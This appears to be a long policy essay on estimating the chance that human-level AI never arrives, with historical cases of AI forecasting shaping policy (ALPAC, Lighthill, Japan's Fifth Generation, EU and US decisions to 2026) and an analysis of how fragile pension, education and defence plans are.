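Some prominent researchers now expect AGI soon. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave his "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. Both men helped found DeepMind, so they know the technology well but also have an interest in its success. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, said in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. A planner shouldn't simply adopt these dates, because Simon and Good were leading experts too. But it would be odd to treat AGI as impossible when people this well informed expect it within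 a few years.

Sceptics often quote a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a claim about current methods, so someone can agree with it and still expect a new approach to succeed by 2040.

### How many experts say "never"?

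A planner can't get this probability from the survey by Grace and colleagues. They fitted each person's answers to a curve that eventually rises to 100 percent, so the average leaves no probability for "never". They recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years.

Two older surveys did offer "never" as an answer. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents by what year they thought there would be a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that HLMI existed. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the median year for the 50 percent level as 2040. Of the 170 respondents, 1.2 percent chose "never" for the 10 percent level, 4.1 percent for the 50 percent level and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent level.

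We can infer from these answers roughly how likely people thought it was that HLMI will never exist. Someone who says the probability of HLMI will never reach 90 percent must give "never" more than a 10 percent chance. About five in six people did not say this, so they gave "never" at most a 10 percent chance. The average probability of "never" was between about 4 and 18 percent, based on the lowest and highest values that fit everyone's answers.

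This group was probably more optimistic than AI researchers in general. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of the AAAI, a more senior and less self-selected group. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who answered, 25 percent chose "never", 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, and none chose within ten years.

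Etzioni's 25 percent is the largest share of experts who answered "never" in these surveys, but it doesn't mean the experts gave "never" a 25 percent chance. Someone who chose "never" may have been certain or may only have thought it the most likely answer. The question was also about machines far beyond human level, so a Fellow could answer "never" and still expect machines to match people. All 80 Fellows answered before language models could hold a conversation.

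### When a proof might be wrong

Giving AGI a probability of zero would be a mistake even for a planner who finds one of the impossibility arguments convincing, because the argument could contain an error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about disasters such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth. If a scientist calculates that the chance of such a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance *if the scientist's argument is sound*, and the chance of an error in the argument is usually much greater than one in a billion.

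Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that disaster follows. The overall chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the scientist's figure of one in a billion.

If the argument is a proof that human-level AI is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and the first term disappears. Suppose a planner is 90 percent sure of the proof and thinks that, if the proof is wrong, human-level AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The planner should then put the overall chance at 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent. A planner who is only 50 percent sure of the proof should put it at 20 percent. To get below 0.1 percent, a planner would have to be more than 99.75 percent sure of the proof.

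These numbers are illustrative, although 40 percent is close to what AI researchers expected in 2023. Grace and colleagues' survey reported 10 percent for 2027 and 50 percent for 2047, and a straight line between them gives 36 percent for 2040. The figure has to come from evidence like this, because a flaw in a proof that AGI is impossible doesn't show how soon AGI will arrive.

It is rarely reasonable to be 99.75 percent sure of a new scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors must be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

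Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in a theory, errors in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and errors in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was in the theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

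The mathematical arguments against AGI are strongest in their theory and calculations, but Lucas and Penrose's argument and the Ingenia theorem are both weakest where they apply the mathematics to human beings. If you are 99 percent sure of the mathematics but only 30 percent sure that it applies to people, you should be about 30 percent sure of the whole argument.

A sceptic could point out that only one of the several arguments for impossibility has to be right, but these arguments overlap. If there were five independent arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Ord and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning and recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments. But Penrose's argument and Landgrebe and Smith's both depend on the brain doing something that no digital computer can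 reproduce. If it doesn't, both fail, so treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one is sound.

Extra uncertainty could either raise or lower a moderate estimate of the probability of AGI. When the estimate is zero or close to it, almost any alternative is higher, so uncertainty tends to raise it. For the same reason, a planner should be equally suspicious of a model that gives AGI a 99.9 percent chance of arriving by 2030, since almost any alternative is lower.

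The same reasoning applies to low estimates above zero, such as the 0.4 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043. If you are 80 percent confident in their calculation and would otherwise say 20 percent, your estimate should be about 4.3 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that they are wrong.

### The cost of being too sure

Forecasters use scoring rules to compare predictions with what happened. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Forecasters minimize their penalty on average by stating the probabilities they really believe.

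| Probability given to AGI by 2040 | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 4% | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If one planner gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance of arriving and another gives it 10 percent, the first scores about 0.10 better under a logarithmic scoring rule if AGI doesn't arrive. If it does arrive, the first scores 4.61 worse, a loss about 44 times as large as the gain. The 0.1 percent forecast is therefore the better choice only if the true chance is below about 2.2 percent.

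An infinite penalty for one mistake is reasonable because a planner who gives an event a probability of zero can't learn from evidence in the usual way. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there. To be consistent, the planner would have to keep saying that human-level AI was impossible even while machines took over one profession after another.

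Other rules, such as the Brier score, penalize mistakes less heavily. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it never exceeds 1. A forecast of 0.1 percent has a better expected score than one of 10 percent whenever the true chance is below about 5 percent. Neither rule measures the money or lives that a mistake could lose, but under both, lowering a forecast from 10 percent to almost zero improves the score only slightly when the lower forecast turns out to be right.

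### Choosing a number

A planner has to use judgement to set a probability for "never", because no formula gives the right one. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave it somewhere between 4 and 18 percent on average. The AAAI Fellows were probably more sceptical, but their question was about superintelligence. Progress since then is a reason to go lower, particularly because language models have done things some sceptics said no machine could do. A planner should also add something for a lasting ban or a catastrophe that ends research, possibilities that Müller and Bostrom told respondents to leave out.

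A probability of about 10 percent for "never" seems reasonable, and a careful person could defend anything from about 3 to 20 percent. A much higher number would require a lot of trust in one of the impossibility arguments, all of which have serious gaps. The number also depends on what counts as human level. Some people think AI has already met the loosest definitions.

For a plan that runs to 2040, the exact probability of "never" matters little. If human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, assuming it ever arrives, then raising the probability of "never" from 3 to 20 percent lowers the overall chance of arrival by 2040 from 48.5 to 40 percent. The assumption about timing matters more. If "never" stays at 10 percent and the chance of arrival by 2040, assuming AI gets there eventually, rises from 30 to 70 percent, the overall chance rises from 27 to 63 percent. A ministry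 with a limited research budget would therefore learn more from studying how fast AI is improving than from trying to settle whether it has a permanent limit.

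## What happened to policies that assumed limited machine capability?

Governments have several times based policy on the view that machines would not be able to do much, at least for a while. Two of those decisions, about machine translation in the United States and AI research in Britain, are more than fifty years old, so their results are fairly clear. Two others, in the European Union and the United States, are recent. Japan made the opposite mistake in the 1980s by expecting too much.

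### The ALPAC report

In the 1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began funding research on machine translation, largely because they wanted to read Russian science. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to advise them on it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee.

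ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two good reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research: the work is intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's work, or it clearly promises to save money or meet a practical need soon. Agencies had funded it mostly for the second reason, so the committee judged it by its practical results.

These were poor. The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human editing. By that definition, nobody had translated general scientific writing by machine, and no such system was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. A 1965 study tested how well people could read machine translations of Russian documents, compared with human translations of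 the same documents:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also saw little need for machine translation. About three-quarters of the papers in one sample of physics abstracts were already in English. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

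The agencies cut their funding sharply. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The Air Force kept using the system it already had.

The ALPAC committee did not declare machine translation impossible, though people sometimes remember it that way. It thought a quick success "very unlikely" but added that nobody could rule one out. It also printed the opinion of MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but could not guess when. Bar-Hillel had made a much stronger claim a few years earlier, writing that machines would never approach qualified human translators.

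The committee also wanted some of the research to continue. Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. According to a covering letter, he wrote this request because of a fear that people who read the report on its own would cut that work too. The fear was reasonable because, as Hutchins (1996) points out, most funded research on computers and language at the time was machine translation.

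The cut was defensible, because the committee had asked whether machines would soon produce useful translations of general scientific text, and they did not for several decades. The committee also found that computers could help human translators. At a German military agency, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their translations. Translators without the list took 66 percent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

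The committee's worst misjudgement was to dismiss, in a footnote, evidence that programs could already translate simple or specially selected passages very well. It said these results had no practical significance. In 1977 a Canadian system called METEO began translating weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and the same few sentence patterns every day, so a program could translate them even if it would have failed on a physics paper.

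The committee also misjudged demand because it counted only the translation people were already paying for, at $9 to $66 per thousand words. Once translation cost almost nothing, people used it for restaurant menus and foreign websites, which hardly anyone would have hired a translator for.

More money in 1966 probably wouldn't have brought good general machine translation forward by many years. The methods that eventually worked needed huge collections of digital text and far more powerful computers. But a few million dollars a year would have been a cheap way to keep more researchers working on the problem until that text and those computers existed.

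### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, had to decide which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, who was famous for his work on the motion of fluids, for an opinion. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

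Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as programs that recognise printed characters or control machines. The second used computers to study the brain and behaviour. The third was a "bridge" that was supposed to connect the other two, mostly by building robots. Lighthill thought the first two were worthwhile and that automation would gradually merge with engineering, and the study of the brain with psychology and biology, but he had little hope for the bridge. He wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised".

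Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among 30 actions at each step, there are about 24 million possible plans of five steps and about 590 trillion of ten. A program that works well in a tiny world of toy blocks may therefore be useless in a real kitchen. AI researchers knew this, and much of their work was finding ways to examine only the promising plans. Lighthill thought such shortcuts worked only when people built in detailed knowledge of a particular problem.

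In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the council published his survey with comments by four other scientists, including Donald Michie, who led robotics research at Edinburgh. McCarthy objected in his own review that Lighthill's classification left out the study of problem-solving for its own sake, which many AI researchers thought they were doing.

Lighthill came closer than ALPAC to claiming a lasting limit. In a televised debate in 1973, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, though he expected specialised automation to succeed. The combinatorial explosion is an obstacle to search rather than to machines in general. AlphaGo later dealt with it by learning from experience which moves were worth considering, so that it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

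After the report, the council reduced its support for AI, and research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Some researchers left the country. Geoffrey Hinton, who did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had trouble finding money in Britain and moved to the United States. Lighthill wasn't responsible for every departure, and neural networks were out of fashion in other countries too.

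The report's judgement of what British AI had achieved by 1973 was harsh but not absurd. Lighthill was also right about general-purpose robots for much longer than most of his opponents expected, since robots still struggle with ordinary housework in 2026. The council's decision was harder to justify. AI research was already cheap, and Lighthill, after two months' acquaintance with the field, could say that it had disappointed people but had no good way of knowing which parts would prove useful later.

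The government changed its mind within ten years. By 1980 American companies were starting to use rule-based expert systems. In 1982 a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom called for a national programme of research in advanced computing. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million for five years, about £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered chips and software as well as AI, which its organisers called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The programme had to recruit from a field that Britain had allowed to shrink, because rebuilding a research workforce takes much longer than restoring its funding.

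Alvey's committee was not responding mainly to a discovery that Lighthill had been wrong. It was worried about Japan.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project, led by the researcher Kazuhiro Fuchi, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason using logic programming. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips.

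In logic programming, people give the computer facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. From "Anna is Ben's mother" and "every mother is a parent", it can infer that Anna is Ben's parent. Existing machines could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. Fuchi's team wanted to reach 100 million to a billion by running many processors at once. The planners hoped such machines would understand speech and pictures and translate between languages using a vocabulary of 100,000 words. They expected the translations to be 90 percent accurate, with people correcting the rest.

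The engineers largely succeeded with the hardware, and their last prototypes reached roughly the lower end of the target. But the machines never understood ordinary language or pictures as the planners had hoped. Ordinary computers were also improving so fast that few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones. By the time the ten years ended in 1992, the government had spent about $400 million. The ministry then offered the software free to anyone.

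The planners wrongly assumed that a computer would become intelligent if it could draw conclusions quickly enough from knowledge that people had written down, an approach Dreyfus had criticised in 1965. They were right that future AI would need enormous numbers of processors working in parallel, but such processors ended up being used to train neural networks. Not all the money was wasted, because it also paid to train a generation of Japanese computer scientists.

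The project had a large effect abroad, where governments mostly took its goals at face value. It helped inspire Britain's Alvey programme, a European research programme, and Strategic Computing, a ten-year American programme with a planned budget of about $1 billion. Within a single decade, British officials had first trusted a sceptic too much and then reacted to other people's optimism, neither time relying on a good independent estimate of what AI could do.

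### A European budget designed for 2050

The European Union plans its spending seven years at a time. Governments settled most of the 2021 to 2027 budget, worth about €1.2 trillion, in 2019 and 2020. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025), the Commission president used AI to illustrate how much had changed since then. She said on 20 May that during the negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected that to happen in 2026.

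The earlier date was fairly conventional. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing nearly every human task by 2060.

The 2050 date may not have affected the budget much. Von der Leyen didn't say who had made the forecast or name any spending that depended on it, and she listed AI with floods and heatwaves as things the EU couldn't predict. Her main complaint was that the budget was too rigid. The EU had committed 90 percent of the money from the start, and the parts it could easily move made up less than 4 percent, or less than €50 billion over seven years to cover 27 countries and every kind of emergency.

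In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen called it "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. In the May speech, she had promised to replace a confusing collection of programmes with a single fund for investment in strategic industries, including AI, space and defence. She had also said the EU would pay recipients in stages, as they met agreed objectives. National governments and the European Parliament have to approve any such budget, and they often change it a great deal first.

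The new forecast caused more trouble than the old one, and in November 2025 more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw it. The National (2025) reported that the Commission had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all profit from high expectations of AI. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported the Commission's reply that it was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson added that plans should not be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier.

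The scientists were right to object to the Commission's evidence, because a government shouldn't rely on three people who sell AI to judge how fast it is improving. But the prediction has proved more accurate than its sources gave reason to expect. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, so AI had at least approached human reasoning in mathematics, though not in everything.

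High expectations of AI can also be expensive. Shrishak and Birhane point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If demand for AI falls short, Europe will have power lines and buildings it doesn't need. A budget that keeps more money in reserve is easier to defend, because the money would help whether AI arrived early or late, and could also be spent on other emergencies, such as floods.

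### American policy before Mythos

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety and share the results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says many of Trump's officials at the time thought people greatly exaggerated what AI could do. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

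In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". In December Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), meant to limit state laws on AI. The following spring, officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety.

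Krishnan rejected only "imminent" AGI, which leaves open whether it will arrive in ten years or never, so the Trump administration is not an example of a government that planned on "never". He also wrote this seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it can't have been why Trump revoked it. Trump wanted less regulation in general and feared losing to China, and would probably have revoked the order whatever his advisers thought about AGI. Still, the belief that powerful AI was not close made it much easier to treat safety tests as an unnecessary burden.

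"Not imminent" was a reasonable forecast for the next few months. GPT-5 was a smaller advance than many people had expected, and in March 2026 AI systems still scored under 1 percent on the new ARC-AGI-3 games.

### A model that could hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The model was extremely good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access. Platformer reports that the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies because it thought the model posed national security risks, while the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

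By May, Trump's officials were discussing government reviews of new models before their release, an idea they had recently mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would let the government test their models early. The testing fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an institute the government had renamed a year before to remove the word "safety". Because the government hadn't closed the institute, there was still an organisation that could do the work. Britain was in a worse position in 1983, after ten years of neglect.

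The administration struggled to agree on a policy. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. NOTUS reported that Sacks had raised concerns about the order's effect on the industry. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it could have hurt America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, so that organisations such as banks and hospitals can fix their software first. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

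According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The shorter period weakens the order, but probably by less than the cancelled ceremony suggested. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach.

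Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. Nobody had to decide whether Mythos was an AGI. A model that falls far short of human level overall can still break into a power company's network, or be better than almost any human at finding software flaws. So even if Krishnan had been completely right about AGI, the policy would have run into the same problem in the same month. His forecast was about general intelligence, but the government also needed to know when AI would first be able to do serious damage.

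Keeping Biden's order might not have solved this problem either. Its reporting rule applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), so a smaller model with a dangerous skill could have not been covered. But companies and officials would have had more practice sharing test results when they suddenly needed to.

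The voluntary arrangement soon came under strain. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the US government demanded that Anthropic block foreign users from its new Fable model. Anthropic halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A European Commission spokesperson said in Euronews (2026) that such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The US demand came within seventeen months of the government describing safety testing as a burden on American companies.

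### The "super intelligence" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the companies endorsed four kinds of check. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have a separate internal team check the safeguards, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the findings.

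Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies examines the accord's wording. The signatories write only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four checks, and they use "will" only for meeting regularly to set standards. The former official also notes that Biden's administration obtained similar but more detailed voluntary promises in 2023.

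The checks could still be useful. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that the day before the meeting, OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's own safety tests. The accord is supposed to encourage such decisions, though nobody outside the company could have forced OpenAI to make this one.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents wherever the law allows. The order came thirteen months after Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI, but it changes only the name and does not predict more capable machines. Trump said he preferred the term because the technology is "not artificial". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*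 that the accord uses the term simply to mean AI. A federal agency could therefore use it for ordinary software such as a spam filter. The legal definition of artificial intelligence stays the same unless Congress changes it.

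## How fragile is a plan that assumes AI stays below human level?

A plan is fragile if it goes badly wrong when one of its assumptions fails. How fragile it is depends on how much people would lose, how late they would notice, and whether they could still change the plan. A café that puts tables outside because it expects a dry day risks one afternoon's takings, and the staff can bring the tables in if it rains. A town that builds houses on a flood plain also relies on dry weather, but it may not find out for forty years that it was wrong, and it can't move the houses.

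Assuming that AI will stay below human level is harmless in a plan for next month. The assumption matters much more in pensions, education and defence, where decisions have effects for decades.

### Pensions and taxes on work

Social Security, the US public pension system, gets most of its money from a tax on earnings, so its finances depend on people having paid work. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects those finances to 2100 in three scenarios:

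| Scenario | Productivity growth per year | Long-run unemployment | Labour's share of GDP from 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.93% | 3.5% | 62.0% |
| Best estimate | 1.63% | 4.5% | 61.2% |
| Unfavourable | 1.33% | 5.5% | 60.5% |

The share of GDP that goes to people for their work fell from 61.7 percent in 2020 to an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025, yet it recovers even in the unfavourable scenario. None of the scenarios includes machines taking over a large part of paid work.

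The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains that there is no consensus on how much AI will raise productivity or for how long, so the actuaries rely on historical trends. They add that a boost from AI would help raise growth from its recent slow pace to the long-run average they already assume. This is defensible as a best estimate. But although the trustees don't say that AI will stay below human level, they are in effect planning for a future in which it affects work about as much as earlier technologies did.

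Human-level AI could help or hurt the pension system. In 2026, Social Security's trustees raised their forecast of productivity growth over the next decade by 0.05 percentage points a year. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, reports that this change improved the 75-year balance by 0.10 percent of taxable payroll, leaving a shortfall of 4.42 percent. If the effect scaled proportionally, an extra percentage point of productivity growth each year for a decade would close nearly half the shortfall.

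But that only works if wages rise along with output. If labour's share fell to 50 percent, earnings would be about 18 percent lower than the trustees expect for an economy of the same size. To make up the difference, productivity would have to grow about one percentage point a year faster than expected for 20 years.

A country with human-level AI might well be richer, so it could pay pensions by taxing profits or consumption. The Social Security and Medicare trustees would probably notice the problem fairly early, since they promise in *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) to re-evaluate the assumptions in later reports. Changing the law is the slow part. Congress last passed a major Social Security rescue in 1983, and Munnell writes that the current shortfall has been evident for almost three decades. The retirement fund will run out in 2032, after which its income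 will cover only 78 percent of promised benefits. Congress has put off a problem with a known date for that long, so it may not replace the main pension tax in a few years.

The trustees could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing a fourth scenario in which labour's share keeps falling. Even if that scenario were unlikely, Congress could use it to work out in advance which other taxes would pay for pensions.

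### Education

A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 22 in 2043 and 65 in 2086. The trustees' projections imply that people will still need education for work throughout that time. After adjusting for age, the trustees expect 60.7 percent of American women and girls aged 16 and over to be working or looking for work in 2100, up from 58.2 percent in 2024. They attribute the increase mainly to longer lives and partly to better education.

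If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, some of this education will have prepared people for jobs that no longer exist. Reading well and reasoning about evidence are useful whatever happens to the job market, but someone ten years into training for one medical specialty has a lot to lose. Schools would notice the problem late, because the first clear sign might be that graduates can't find work, years after they chose their courses.

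Changing a syllabus is easier than giving people back the years they spent training. Later specialisation and affordable courses for adults would therefore make education less fragile. They would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because people already change careers.

### National security

Unlike pension actuaries, military planners mostly don't publish their assumptions in great detail. One official assumption about AI did become public. When the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050.

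Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine that an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A government that had planned for weaker AI could suddenly find its computer networks very hard to defend. It might learn about the model from a press release, its spies or an attack. It could install new software within weeks, but a warship designed today may have to serve into the 2060s.

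RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe is underprepared for AGI and risks having to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic influence. It says it is too early to know whether AGI is near. That uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for defence ministries to wait. As Sarma and colleagues point out in their review for RAND, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they consider such events unlikely.

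### When does preparing pay?

Suppose that preparing costs C and that human-level AI would cause an average loss of L if nobody prepared. That average includes the cases in which it arrives and does no harm. If preparing reduces the loss by a fraction r, and p is the probability that human-level AI arrives during the period of the plan, then preparing saves p × r × L on average. It is worth the cost if

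p > C / (rL)

With C = 1, L = 100 and r = 0.2, the threshold is 5 percent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the preparations work. It also depends on how long they take, since a defence that takes ten years to build would come too late if AGI arrives in five. Suppose for simplicity that if AGI arrives in the next 20 years, it is equally likely to arrive in any of them, and that a measure has no effect until it is finished. A measure that takes ten years would then be ready in time in half of the cases, and one that takes fifteen years in a quarter.

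| Share of the loss prevented if ready (r) | Ready at once | Takes 10 years | Takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 1% | 100% | Never pays | Never pays |

Someone who gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving in that time and someone who gives it 60 percent should both fund every measure in the first two rows. They would disagree only about a measure that prevents 5 percent of the loss and takes ten years. For most of the table, then, finding out whether a measure works is more important than refining the forecast.

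A long lead time raises the threshold, but it is also a reason to start early. If a government waits five years to begin a ten-year programme, the chance of finishing in time falls from a half to a quarter. A measure that takes only a few weeks can wait for better evidence.

Many measures also have effects that don't depend on AGI. If better software security costs 1 but saves 0.6 by preventing ordinary crime, its net cost is 0.4 and the threshold falls from 5 to 2 percent. If it saves more than 1, it is worth doing even if AGI is impossible. But if a licensing rule costs 1 to run and causes another 3 in damage by driving small companies out of business, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

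### Preparing too little and preparing too much

Sarma and colleagues present the argument that preparing too much for transformative AI is safer than preparing too little. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have hired experts and built testing laboratories earlier than necessary, but could still use both.

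They then argue that over-preparing can also do damage. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can, and limits on open-source AI could leave a few laboratories in control. Rules can also hinder people who use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

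Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any level of spending. Under the threshold rule, if L is 10,000 instead of 100, a measure that costs 1 and prevents a fifth of the loss is worth funding whenever the chance of AGI exceeds 0.05 percent. Even a measure that prevents only a thousandth of the loss is worth funding if the chance exceeds 10 percent. Anyone who wants money for a project can therefore justify it by assuming a larger loss.

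A bigger disaster, however, makes every measure against it look better, so its size doesn't help a planner choose between them. If two measures cost the same and one prevents 200 times as much of the loss, it is the better choice however large the loss, L, is. A planner with a fixed budget should ask advocates for evidence about r, the share of the loss their measure would prevent. In some cases r may even be negative. For example, a crash programme to build AGI before China does might make a war more likely, and then no probability of AGI would justify it on these grounds.

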